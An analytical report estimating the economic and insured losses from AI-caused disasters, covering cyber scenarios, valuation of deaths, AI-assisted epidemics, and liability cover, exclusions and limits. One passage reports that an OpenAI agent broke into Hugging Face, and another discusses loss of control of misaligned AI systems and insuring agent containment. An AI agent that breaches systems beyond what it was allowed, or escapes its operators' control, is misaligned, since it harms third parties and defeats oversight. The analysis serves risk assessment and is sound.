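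CyberCube, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and Lloyd's all gain if customers expect large losses, though a commercial motive doesn't make their estimates wrong. CyberCube sells cyber risk models to insurers, and Lloyd's handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber premiums. AIUC, which published Trout and colleagues' report, certifies and insures AI agents, and Rosanes reports that some people in the industry think its warnings are overstated for that reason. An AIUC employee writing for the Institute for Law & AI describes the market as "frothing" with start-ups that want to price AI risk.

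### From $100 billion to several trillion

Rosanes describes Trout and colleagues' warning as a risk scenario, not a forecast. The warning includes no specific event, probability or breakdown of the damage. Trout and colleagues refer to the Sybil and blackout scenarios for the trillions in losses.

One way to check whether those two support the claim is to adjust for growth by restating each loss as the same share of today's US economy, which produces about $30 trillion a year.

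| Scenario | Original estimate | Same share of a $30 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout, standard | $243 billion, US | $0.4 trillion |
| Blackout, most extreme | Over $1 trillion, US | Over $1.6 trillion |
| Payments system, weighted average | $1.1 trillion, US | $1.2 trillion |
| Sybil database, standard | 8% of a year's world output | $2.4 trillion |
| Sybil database, most extreme | 26% of a year's world output | $7.8 trillion |

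Only the Sybil scenario reaches several trillion, and only if the United States suffers in proportion to the rest of the world. It depends most heavily on the assumption that people stop trusting the technology, so Trout and colleagues' figure depends on the same assumption about AI.

They add a clampdown by regulators as a fourth way the damage could spread, alongside the loss of insurance, the halt in adoption and the withdrawal of investors. If the disaster was an accident, they think it could set adoption back by a decade, as they say happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima.

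The US economy has come to rely on AI investment. Trout and colleagues cite some estimates that it contributed more than a percentage point of growth in 2025, and they put spending on AI infrastructure at $400 billion a year. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned to spend about $725 billion that year. AI-related companies have also produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. A frightening accident could end the AI investment when investors already suspect a bubble, and falling share prices would then make households and companies poorer.

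A rough calculation shows how much has to go wrong. A loss of $3 trillion over five years is 2% of US output in every one of those years. The International Monetary Fund study that Trout and colleagues use elsewhere expects AI to raise US output by up to 5.4% over ten years. If that gain arrives evenly:

1. AI adds 0.54% to output in the first year and 2.7% by the fifth, which comes to about $2.6 trillion over the five years.
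2. A disaster that stopped the whole gain for five years would therefore cost $2.6 trillion.
3. A disaster that delayed adoption by one year would cost about $0.9 trillion.
4. Halving the four companies' planned spending for one year would remove at most another $0.4 trillion, and less in practice, because much of the money buys imported chips.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 can be used to estimate losses from ordinary fear and disruption. Their total cost was between 2.7 and 6.6 times the direct damage, depending on whether one uses Trout and colleagues' total or the larger early estimate. For $100 billion in direct damage, those multiples give a total of $270 billion to $660 billion. Adding the losses from a one-year delay and a one-year investment slump brings the total to between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion, with some double counting. Losses would reach several trillion dollars only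 if companies abandoned AI for years or the disaster set off a financial crisis.

Past cyber disasters give little reason to expect companies to abandon the technology. After NotPetya, Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days and went on using the same kinds of software. CrowdStrike crashed millions of its customers' computers, yet 97% of its subscription revenue renewed in the months that followed, as companies found it easier to stay with a supplier than to replace it. However, both events were less than a tenth the size of the one Trout and colleagues have in mind, unless NotPetya is measured by the White House's figure, and neither killed enough people to turn the public against computers.

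Withdrawal of insurance is the least convincing of the four mechanisms for a cyber disaster. Banks insisted on terrorism cover in 2002, but few lenders yet require cover for a borrower's AI agents, and most companies adopted the technology without knowing whether their policies covered it. Insurers could still do harm if they excluded AI from policies that companies must have, such as the liability cover that many contracts require.

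An investment crash is the most plausible way for losses to reach the trillions, but it makes the estimate hard to interpret because disappointing profits could cause the same crash, as Trout and colleagues acknowledge. If AI shares are overvalued, a disaster might only bring forward a fall that was coming anyway, so it would be wrong to count all of the lost output as the cost of the disaster.

On this evidence, $100 billion of direct damage would most likely cost the United States $0.3 trillion to $2 trillion in total. The total could reach several trillion dollars if trust in AI collapsed for years. No existing scenario explains why that would happen, and the one that produces losses this large assumes it.

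### Making insurers price AI scenarios

Better estimates might come from requiring insurers to calculate their own potential losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US Treasury treat AI as it treats terrorism. Under a 2002 law that shares terrorism losses between the government and insurers, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office runs a yearly "data call", in which it describes a hypothetical attack in detail and asks insurers what they would owe.

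In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and, at about the same time, use malware to disable a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that the cloud service returns within 168 hours. Each insurer then estimates its claims, the amount it would pay before federal help began, and the amount the government would pay. The 2024 scenario was a car bomb in Atlanta laced with radioactive caesium, and the Treasury even specified which medical costs to count for workers in the contaminated area. In an earlier exercise, an attack on nuclear power plants produced total losses of more than $240 billion.

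Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for insurers with at least $10 million of premiums in the relevant kinds of cover, and at least 90% respond. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that more than 700 companies took part that year, compared with 57 in a similar exercise at Lloyd's in 2023. The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter and colleagues argue that an AI version would give regulators and insurers practice in thinking about events that have never happened, and that underwriting would discredit the least plausible fears as well as confirm the serious ones.

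They accept that AI disasters may be harder to describe than a bombing, since one failure could set off others around the world. But they argue that insurers can reuse what they know, because a cyberattack or a bioweapon causes the same kinds of claims whether or not AI helped. They also point out that terrorism was thought uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and now has a thriving insurance market. That precedent is weaker than it looks, because the federal government has promised to pay most of the largest terrorism losses, and a data call alone would not give insurers a similar promise for AI.

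The method would suit some AI scenarios better than others. An insurer asked about a plane crash in Virginia can look up which buildings it covers near the coordinates, but to answer a question about a defect in a widely used model, it would need to know which customers use the model and for what. Most insurers have never collected that information. The first year's answers would be poor, but a Treasury request would force insurers to start collecting this information and would show how far they disagree about whether their existing policies cover AI losses at all.

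A data call would also not test the step from billions to trillions, because it measures insured losses. Insurers can estimate what they would owe if a model failed for a week, but they have no special knowledge of whether their customers would ever use a model again.

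## Loss estimates for AI-caused disasters that kill many people

Most of the estimated cost of a cyber disaster is lost trade and output. When a disaster kills many people, the largest cost is often the value economists put on the deaths, which varies greatly with the method. One US federal agency uses $14.2 million per death, based on what people would give up to avoid a small risk of dying. By comparison, US life insurers' contractual payments averaged about $27,000 per death in 2020.

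### Three ways to price a death

Government agencies use the value of a statistical life to put a dollar value on preventing deaths. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $142 for a safety measure that cuts their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $14.2 million, and on average the measure saves one life. Economists mostly infer such amounts by comparing the pay in dangerous jobs with the pay in safer ones. The yearly table that accompanies the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025, an increase due to higher prices and incomes.

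Agencies disagree about whether every death should count the same. The Consumer Product Safety Commission doubled the value for children in 2024. The economist Kip Viscusi, cited in a Federal Register notice (2026), had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach. One Department of Health and Human Services method values the years lost, at about $500,000 per year of full health. *Weighing the Cost of the Pandemic* (2022), by the Washington think tank IFP, applies this method to COVID-19. A person with ten years left at 70% of full health loses seven healthy years, worth about $3 million once future years are discounted at 3%.

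Courts base damages for a death mainly on what the victim's family lost. If a 40-year-old earned $70,000 a year and spent $20,000 of it on herself, her family loses $50,000 a year, or $1.25 million over 25 years before discounting. The court may add something for grief and lost companionship. The lost earnings of a retired victim may be close to zero. Most claims settle privately, so there is no reliable national average. The best public substitute is probably the awards from the federal fund that compensated families after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fund estimated each victim's lost earnings, added set amounts for suffering and bereavement, and subtracted life insurance. The average award for a death was about $2.1 million, or roughly $3.7 million in 2026 dollars.

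Life insurance pays the amount stated in the policy. Life insurers paid about $1 billion for the 2,976 deaths on 11 September 2001, or some $0.6 million per death in 2026 dollars. In 2020, US life insurers paid about $90 billion in death benefits and 3.4 million people died, an average of about $27,000 per death. Many of the 11 September victims had well-paid office jobs with good benefits, while most Americans who die are old, and many have a small policy or none.

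### What 100,000 deaths would cost

| Method | Per death, in today's dollars | 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a statistical life | $14.2 million | $1.42 trillion |
| Compensation, at the September 11 fund's average | $3.7 million | $370 billion |
| Life insurance, if victims had as much cover as those of September 11 | $0.6 million | $60 billion |
| Life insurance, at the average for all US deaths in 2020 | $0.03 million | $3 billion |

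The $1.42 trillion counts as economic loss and equals about 5% of a year's US output, but no insurer or anyone else would have to pay it. The $370 billion would be owed only if courts found someone liable, and families would collect it only if that party or its insurers had the money. Life insurers would owe $3 billion to $60 billion regardless of who was to blame, depending mostly on the victims' ages and jobs.

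The method of valuing deaths also affects comparisons between disasters. Trout and colleagues count $14 billion for loss of life on September 11, or $4.7 million per victim. Using the Department of Transportation's value per life would raise that to $42 billion. Direct damage would rise from $56 billion to $84 billion, and the ratio of total loss to direct damage would fall from 2.7 to 2.1.

### What COVID-19 cost the United States

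Trout and colleagues use COVID-19 to illustrate the losses an AI-assisted pathogen could cause. They say the pandemic caused more than $10 trillion of direct health losses in the United States alone, in 2026 dollars, citing Cutler and Summers (2020). *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* forecast a total cost of $16.1 trillion, including $8.5 trillion of harm to health. Adjusted for inflation, the health portion is nearly $11 trillion, which is consistent with the figure Trout and colleagues give. However, it is a forecast from October 2020, not a measured loss, and it includes anxiety and depression as well as deaths.

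The appendix to the article sets out the calculation:

1. **Deaths.** The official count was 190,000 in late September 2020, and 5,000 deaths a week for another year would add 260,000. Adding 40% for extra deaths from other causes gives about 625,000. At $7 million each, they cost $4.4 trillion.
2. **Lasting illness.** Some 3.2 million people would survive severe or critical disease, and a third of them would have long-term complications. Each of those loses 35% of the value of a life, for a total of $2.6 trillion.
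3. **Mental health.** Surveys found 79 million more adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression than in 2019. At $20,000 each for one year, this costs $1.6 trillion.
4. **Lost output.** The Congressional Budget Office cut its projections of output for 2020 to 2030 by $7.6 trillion between January and July 2020.

Several of these choices make the estimate conservative. Cutler and Summers valued each life at $7 million, though they note that environmental and health regulators commonly assume $10 million. Judging by the chart in the appendix, the output figures are in 2012 dollars, so the total mixes price levels and understates the lost output.

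Eighteen months later, IFP redid the calculation with better data and arrived at a similar total with very different parts.

| Cost, in trillions of dollars | Cutler and Summers, October 2020 | IFP, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4.4 | 3.3 to 6.5 |
| Lasting illness | 2.6 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Mental health | 1.6 | 2.3 to 6.3 |
| *All harm to health* | *8.5* | *6.4 to 15.7* |
| Lost output | 7.6 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
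| Lost schooling | Not counted | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| Real cost of relief programmes | Not counted | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Total | 16.1 | 10 to 22 |

The two estimates agree on the total mostly by luck. Output recovered much faster than the Congressional Budget Office had expected, partly because of government relief, so the loss of output was less than a third of the forecast. But far more people died than the earlier estimate assumed. IFP put excess deaths at 1.08 million by April 2022 and expected up to 1.4 million in the end. Its cost for deaths is still close to the earlier one because it valued the years of life lost, which gives $3.0 million to $4.6 million per death instead of $7 million.

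*Assessing the impact of one million COVID-19 deaths in America* (Silva, Goosby and Reid, 2023) uses a different method and reaches a similar value per death. It combines the effect on national income with the value of the lives lost, and puts the welfare loss at $3.57 trillion, or $3.57 million per death. At the Department of Transportation's value for 2020, $11.6 million per death, the same million deaths would cost $11.6 trillion. Estimates of the cost of the deaths alone therefore vary by a factor of three for the same number of deaths.

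Most of the mental health figure also rests on judgement. IFP assumed that a person with anxiety, depression and an eating disorder suffers three separate losses of $20,000 a year, and that the conditions last two years. That assumption contributes up to $6.3 trillion, almost as much as the highest estimate for the deaths.

On either set of figures, the pandemic's total cost was 1.4 to 1.9 times the harm to health, far below the multiple of twenty or more on which Trout and colleagues based their warning of several trillion dollars in lost output. A severe epidemic could still cost trillions without a large multiple, because at $14.2 million per death, about 70,000 deaths amount to $1 trillion.

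IFP also estimated that a future natural pandemic would cost the United States at least $5 trillion, assuming that it would be less deadly than COVID-19 and that a better response would halve the other costs. IFP warned that a pathogen could also be much worse, with a fatality rate ten times that of COVID-19. No comparable published estimate exists for an epidemic caused with the help of AI, so COVID-19 remains the main reference point. The comparison is imperfect because an engineered pathogen might spread less well than a natural one or kill younger people, who lose more years of life and are more likely to have life insurance.

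### Insured losses from an attack on a city

The best estimates of what insurers would owe after a mass-casualty attack are twenty years old. In a letter to a presidential working group, the American Academy of Actuaries (2006) estimated these losses, with help from the modelling company AIR Worldwide, for a truck bomb and for two sizes of attack with a chemical, nuclear, biological or radiological weapon in each of four cities. Such models estimate the damage to each building and the number of people with each class of injury, then apply the usual cost of each. The table shows some of the results in billions of 2006 dollars, before tax and reinsurance.

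| Kind of cover | New York, large attack | New York, medium attack | Washington, large attack | Des Moines, large attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | 483.7 | 313.2 | 126.7 | 31.4 |
| Commercial property | 158.3 | 77.8 | 31.5 | 4.1 |
| Group life | 82.0 | 37.7 | 22.5 | 3.4 |
| Homes | 38.7 | 10.3 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| General liability | 14.4 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Motor | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
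| Total | 778.1 | 446.5 | 196.8 | 42.3 |

The largest total, $778 billion, is nearly $1.3 trillion in 2026 dollars. The Academy called it "a very bad case", but not the worst one. Property and casualty insurers would have owed $696 billion of it, 68% more than the $414 billion of surplus they held in September 2005. The truck bomb, which the Academy thought more likely to recur, cost at most $12 billion.

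Between 73% and 82% of each total in the table is workers' compensation and group life, which cover harm to people rather than buildings. They made up only 9% of the insured loss from the 11 September attacks. Workers' compensation dominates because state law fixes what it covers, and insurers can neither cap it nor exclude terrorism, according to RAND, a research organisation. GAO's *Terrorism Insurance* (2006) found that property insurers had tried to exclude nearly all losses from these weapons, though some exclusions might not survive in court. Even if every property claim failed, the New York loss would be about $580 billion.

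An epidemic would produce a different pattern of claims. A worker injured in an attack on her office clearly has a workers' compensation claim. A worker who catches a disease may have trouble proving that she caught it at work rather than at home or on a train, and children and retired people have no such claim. The actuaries' estimates are therefore a better guide to disasters that strike workplaces than to epidemics.

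RAND reached much less alarming conclusions at about the same time. It simulated anthrax attacks inside a building and across a city, and an airliner hitting a large office building. RAND's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Creates Effective Mechanism for Sharing Financial Risk* (2005) found that taxpayers would probably not have to support insurers, because federal payments began only when insured losses covered by the programme passed $15 billion. RAND's *Distribution of Losses from Large Terrorist Attacks* made exceptions for a nuclear detonation, a highly effective outdoor anthrax release and a series of large attacks on major buildings. The two sets of results are compatible because the Academy modelled the kind of event that RAND treated as a rare exception. RAND also expected uninsured losses to be common, and the Academy's figures exclude them.

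Insurers have not produced much better estimates since. The American Academy of Actuaries was still using the 2006 figures in 2014. GAO has explained that insurers cannot estimate how often such attacks will happen or how severe they will be, so they look at worst cases, some of which would bankrupt them. Its 2006 report lists four conditions for an insurable risk: enough similar past events to predict from, a measurable loss, an event that happens by chance, and a loss that would not be catastrophic for the insurer. An attack with one of these weapons generally fails most or all of them. An accident caused by an AI system would happen by chance, but it could fail the other three.

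### What AI developers call severe harm

AI developers set their own thresholds for disasters, mainly to decide which model capabilities need extra safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since rewritten, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as an example of a catastrophe.

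If each death is valued at $14.2 million, the death and damage thresholds in these definitions are far apart. The $200 billion damage threshold equals about 14,000 deaths, while 2,000 deaths come to $28 billion, so a disaster can qualify through deaths at about a seventh of the value required for damage. The thresholds in California's SB 53 are much closer, at $0.7 billion for 50 deaths and $1 billion for property damage. Trout and colleagues describe societal-scale risks as direct losses of hundreds of billions of dollars or more, which matches the developers' damage threshold.

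An accident that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under California law if an AI model had contributed in one of the listed ways, but it would fall well short of OpenAI's definition. The thresholds don't estimate what a disaster would cost or how much of the loss would be insured.

### How plausible these disasters are

The most useful forecast covers an event of the same size as the worked example. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, how likely humans were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models matched a team of top virologists on a difficult test of laboratory knowledge, and fell back to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was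 compulsory.

Most of the specialists did not expect models to reach that level before 2030, but according to the researchers, a model released in April 2025 had already reached it.

| Case | Chance in a year | Chance in ten years | Expected cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI reaches the test level | 0.3% | 3% | $4 billion |
| After, without new safeguards | 1.5% | 14% | $21 billion |
| After, with safeguards and screening | 0.4% | 4% | $6 billion |

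The last column multiplies the yearly chance by $1.42 trillion, the cost of 100,000 deaths at the US value per death. The result is too low for an epidemic that kills millions and too high if most victims live in countries that use a lower one.

The specialists' estimates imply that a human-caused epidemic would be rarer than the one-in-200-year event insurers test against if the safeguards were in place, and much more likely than that without them. But one survey of 46 people is weak evidence, especially about an event with no precedent in the modern record.

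Sceptics have good reason to think even these chances are too high, because groups that tried to kill large numbers of people with biological weapons have mostly failed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks killed nobody, and it turned to nerve gas, which killed more than a dozen people in Tokyo in 1995. The anthrax letters sent in the United States in 2001 killed five. The American Academy of Actuaries argues, however, that the historical record is of little use for such weapons, because terrorists' failure to use them so far does not guarantee that they never will. Insurers who relied on the record before September 2001 were badly wrong. Still, the failed attacks show that intention and money were not enough, so the plausibility of these disasters depends heavily on whether AI supplies what was missing.

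Some researchers doubt that language models make biological attacks easier. In a RAND experiment published in 2024, teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with the help of a language model and some with only the internet, and expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. That study used models from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current ones. In 2025 the research group SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% on its virology test, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. The test doesn't show that a novice could succeed in the laboratory, because laboratory work is harder than answering questions.

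Some of the people giving these warnings can benefit from them. Trout and colleagues cite the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, for the claim that AI could enable bioterrorism. Developers can gain from describing their products as powerful, and insurers can gain from frightened customers. But the forecasters in the 2025 survey, who had no such product to sell, also thought the risk had grown. The insurers GAO interviewed in 2006 gave up premiums to avoid these risks, which they probably would not have done if they thought the danger was imaginary.

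The evidence suggests that an AI-assisted epidemic with 100,000 deaths is unlikely in any given year but plausible enough to plan for, though it doesn't support a precise probability. The safeguards are also uncertain, because a company can restrict a model it runs on its own computers but cannot recall one it has published for anyone to download.

### Losing control of an AI system

Trout and colleagues also list losing control of AI systems whose goals have diverged from their operators' intentions. They do not estimate its cost, and there is no sound basis for an estimate. The closest real events, such as the breach of Hugging Face, were small, and their costs are not public.

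If an AI system did limited damage before people stopped it, the loss would consist of disabled computers, interrupted trade, stolen money and deaths, all of which already have estimates. The cyber scenarios and the values above would give a rough idea of the total. The loss would depend on what the system could reach, how long it took anyone to notice and whether shutting it down would also stop services people relied on. Nobody can yet put a probability on any of these, so an insurer could calculate the loss for one described scenario but not the average loss it should charge for.

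Nobody can insure against human extinction, but Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring the risks correlated with it may help to control them. An insurer that must pay when an AI agent escapes and causes a modest loss has a reason to check how well its client contains its agents, and better containment would also reduce the chance of something far worse. But an insurer with a $100 million policy limit loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $100 million or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one.

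Multiplying the world's population by $14.2 million puts the cost of human extinction at about $115,000 trillion, or roughly a thousand years of world output. The figure is meaningless because it extends a price people put on small risks to the certain death of everyone, and nobody would be left to pay it or receive the money.

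## How much of an AI loss insurers would owe

If AI caused an economic loss of $100 billion, insurers would probably owe roughly $20 billion, though defensible assumptions give anything from $7.5 billion to $53 billion. The $100 billion includes damage, theft, repairs and interrupted trade, but not output lost later or the value of lives.

Insurers cover a larger share of losses from natural catastrophes. Aon counted $260 billion of economic losses from natural disasters in 2025, of which $127 billion, or 49%, was insured. Swiss Re estimated the same share. The uninsured 51% is called the protection gap. Artemis, a news service about catastrophe bonds, reports that this was the smallest gap Aon has recorded.

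The gap between economic and insured losses was small mainly because of where the disasters happened. Insurance Business' *‘Quiet’ catastrophe year still pushes losses past $100bn for sixth year* reports that nearly half of the year's economic losses were in the United States, where more owners have insurance. *Aon Climate Report Shows Lower Losses, Persistent Risk Gaps* (2026) reports that the US accounted for 79% of insured losses in the first quarter of 2026 and that the gap fell to 46%. A modelled average is a better guide than one good year. Verisk's *Global insured catastrophe losses now expected to average $171 billion annually* puts the insured share at 38% worldwide and 22% in Europe.

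Much of an AI loss would reach insurers only if the victims could hold a company responsible. Storm damage to a house is simpler to insure because the owner buys the policy, often at the bank's insistence, and nobody has to prove who caused the storm.

### From $100 billion to the insured loss

Four deductions turn an economic loss into the amount that liability insurers owe:

insured loss = E × a × b × c × d

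- E is the economic loss.
- a is the share of E for which a company is legally liable.
- b is the share of that liability that falls on companies with liability insurance.
- c is the share of the insured companies' liability that their policies do not exclude.
- d is the share of the remaining amount that is within the policies' limits.

| Deduction | Low share | Left | High share | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
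| Economic loss | | $100 billion | | $100 billion |
| Harm for which nobody is liable (a) | 20% | $20 billion | 60% | $60 billion |
| Harm the liable company did not insure (b) | 50% | $10 billion | 90% | $54 billion |
| Excluded harm (c) | 20% | $2 billion | 80% | $43 billion |
| Harm above policy limits (d) | 25% | $0.5 billion | 75% | $32 billion |

The high result is 65 times the low one. Exclusions contribute the most to that difference, a factor of four, and the insurance that liable companies buy contributes the least. The extremes are unlikely because all four shares would have to be at the same end of their ranges. The middle assumptions of 40%, 70%, 50% and 50% give $7 billion.

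### Who is legally liable

OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers have similar terms, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A company that pays $1 million a year for a model and loses $40 million because of a defect in it could therefore recover at most $1 million from the developer. The large developers promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims over deaths, discrimination, defamation or fraud.

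The contract does not limit what other people can claim, but they must show that someone is legally responsible. British law mostly does not treat AI as a product, so an injured person has to prove negligence, and there is no settled standard of care for AI companies. The European Union withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. It has extended its product liability rules to software, but the original 1985 rules led to few successful claims. In the United States, a 1996 law known as Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post. AI companies may get less protection from it because they contribute to the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted in *Hindustan Times*.

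The company that used the model is often easier to hold liable than the developer. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot invented a discount. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* reports that courts are less likely to blame a developer that clearly disclosed its model's limitations. Insurers then face liability spread across thousands of ordinary businesses instead of a few AI companies.

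The victim of a breach by an AI agent may have little power to make demands of the agent's developer. An OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and CSIS notes that Hugging Face had little explicit leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. Hugging Face asked for a full log of the agent's actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

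The low figure of 20% fits a disaster in which most of the loss is companies' own lost business, and the high figure of 60% fits one that mostly harms customers and the public, who can sue whoever used the model. Both figures are judgements. If criminals caused the loss, they would be liable, but victims could rarely collect from them.

### Whether the liable company has insurance

Most established businesses have some liability insurance, partly because customers routinely refuse to deal with suppliers that cannot prove they have it, as CSIS points out. That supports a high figure of 90%.

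The low figure of 50% is for a loss that falls heavily on AI developers, which have little insurance compared with the claims they face. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay its $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer that a company owns to insure itself. Unless it buys reinsurance, a captive pays claims with its owner's money, so it does little to help victims if the owner goes bankrupt.

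Developers' lack of cover is only partly their choice. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. He has an interest in saying so, but Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets, also says the market lacks enough capacity for these companies.

### What the policies exclude

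Standard wording for excluding AI, written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), came into use in the United States in January 2026. ISO is the Verisk unit that writes the forms most US commercial insurers use. AI Central's *The coverage gap* describes the two main versions. Form CG 40 47 removes generative AI from a general liability policy's cover for both bodily injury and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation and some copyright claims. Form CG 40 48 removes it only from the latter. If a chatbot's instructions led to many deaths, a company with CG 40 47 in its policy would have no general liability cover for the claims, but a company with CG 40 48 might.

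Some insurers have gone further. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including claims over products that merely incorporate it. For example, a delivery company might plan its routes with AI software. If one of its vans hit a pedestrian and the pedestrian's lawyer alleged that the software had contributed, the insurer could try to refuse an ordinary road accident claim.

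More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved. AIG, for example, says it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically and has no plans to apply the exclusion. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers in 2026 that AI exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would recommend clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. However, ISO is considering further exclusions for AI agents, and the law firm Fenwick warns that insurers are also narrowing cover less visibly, by changing definitions and application questions.

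Two studies have tried to measure how much cover is left. The low figure of 20% comes from a table that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, adapted from Aon's work. The table compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate insurance. CSIS counts 13 combinations with cover available, 9 with limited cover and 90 with none, so about 20% have some cover. This probably understates a company's protection, because an employment claims policy does not cover patent disputes whether or not AI is involved, and a company needs only one of its policies to cover a loss. The 22 combinations with some cover average 1.6 per kind of risk, so a company with all eight policies might have cover for many of the risks.

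The high figure of 80% comes from *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared 55 AI threats, such as false answers, deepfake fraud and hijacked agents, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently used public documents to classify each of the 1,430 combinations. In 969 of them, the insurer took no public position or the product was unrelated to the threat.

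| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of the 461 with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Product expressly covers it | 243 | 52.7% |
| Product neither covers nor excludes it clearly | 127 | 27.5% |
| Product or exclusion form rules it out | 91 | 19.7% |

About 80% of the combinations with a position are therefore not excluded. This figure is optimistic because Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if an insurer advertised cover for it. They call their count of covered threats an upper bound and say it does not predict which claims insurers would pay. They also counted ISO's form as excluding only three threats, though they think courts could apply its wording to many more. If every unclear combination turned out to be excluded, the share with cover would fall from 80% to 53%.

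Neither study weights the combinations by money, and cover is not concentrated where losses are common. A companion paper to Leung and colleagues' study compared the 55 threats with 3,054 recorded AI incidents. Seven products expressly covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three products covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat.

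Leung and colleagues found no product that covered losses spreading across many insurers' clients from one developer's failure. The best they found was unclear cover in individual policies. Trout and colleagues, who want more AI insurance, recommend that insurers exclude failures of an outside developer's model until they can measure the risk. If insurers followed that advice, the third share would be close to zero for the disaster that worries them most. The exclusion would be hard to apply, because without good technical logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the way a company set it up caused the harm.

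### What the limits allow

Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, and the specialists AIUC and Armilla offer up to $50 million and $25 million respectively. Trout and colleagues say that such limits are a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest users of AI will need, although they think total cover of billions of dollars per company is achievable by 2030. Some older policies have a lower cap, called a sub-limit, for AI losses. For example, a $100 million cyber policy might pay at most $5 million for an AI loss.

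These limits reduce a claim less when more companies share the liability. In the high case, insured companies owe $43 billion after exclusions. If they share it equally and each has a $50 million limit, the limits cover the full amount only if there are at least 860 companies.

| Liable companies | Each owes | Insurers pay | Above the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $43 billion | $0.05 billion | $43 billion |
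| 100 | $430 million | $5 billion | $38 billion |
| 1,000 | $43 million | $43 billion | Nothing |

Policy limits protect insurers almost completely from a disaster that is one company's fault, but not at all from the same disaster spread evenly over a thousand companies. According to AI Central, Kalinich told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but could not price a developer's mistake that led to thousands of claims at once. Ten thousand claims of $5 million each would total $50 billion, a hundred times the larger of his figures.

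In the low case, ten companies share the remaining $2 billion and insurers pay $50 million for each, or 25% of the total. In the high case, thousands of companies share the liability unequally, and deductibles and limits exclude a quarter of it from coverage.

How a policy defines a single loss can also change how much the insurer owes. Suppose a faulty AI agent gives 40 clients of an accounting firm the same bad advice, which costs each client $1 million. The firm's policy pays up to $5 million per loss and $20 million per year. The insurer pays $5 million if the 40 errors count as one loss, but the full annual limit of $20 million if they count separately. Insurers had the same argument over whether the attacks on the twin towers were one event or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies covering AI should state whether similar errors traceable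 to one bad dataset count as one loss.

### Victims' own insurance

The formula leaves out policies that pay for a company's own losses, such as property, business interruption and cyber cover. These don't require anyone to be at fault, and they can cost insurers more than liability. Liability claims accounted for only $7.5 billion of the $32.5 billion insured loss from the September 11 attacks.

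Past cyber losses suggest how much such policies might pay. Insurers owed about 30% of the loss from NotPetya and perhaps 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses from the CrowdStrike outage, and in the Lloyd's blackout scenario they owed 7% to 9%. Taking 7%, 15% and 30% of whatever liability insurance leaves unpaid gives these totals for a $100 billion loss:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
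| Liability insurance | $0.5 billion | $7.0 billion | $32.4 billion |
| Victims' own insurance | $7.0 billion | $14.0 billion | $20.3 billion |
| Total | $7.5 billion | $21.0 billion | $52.7 billion |

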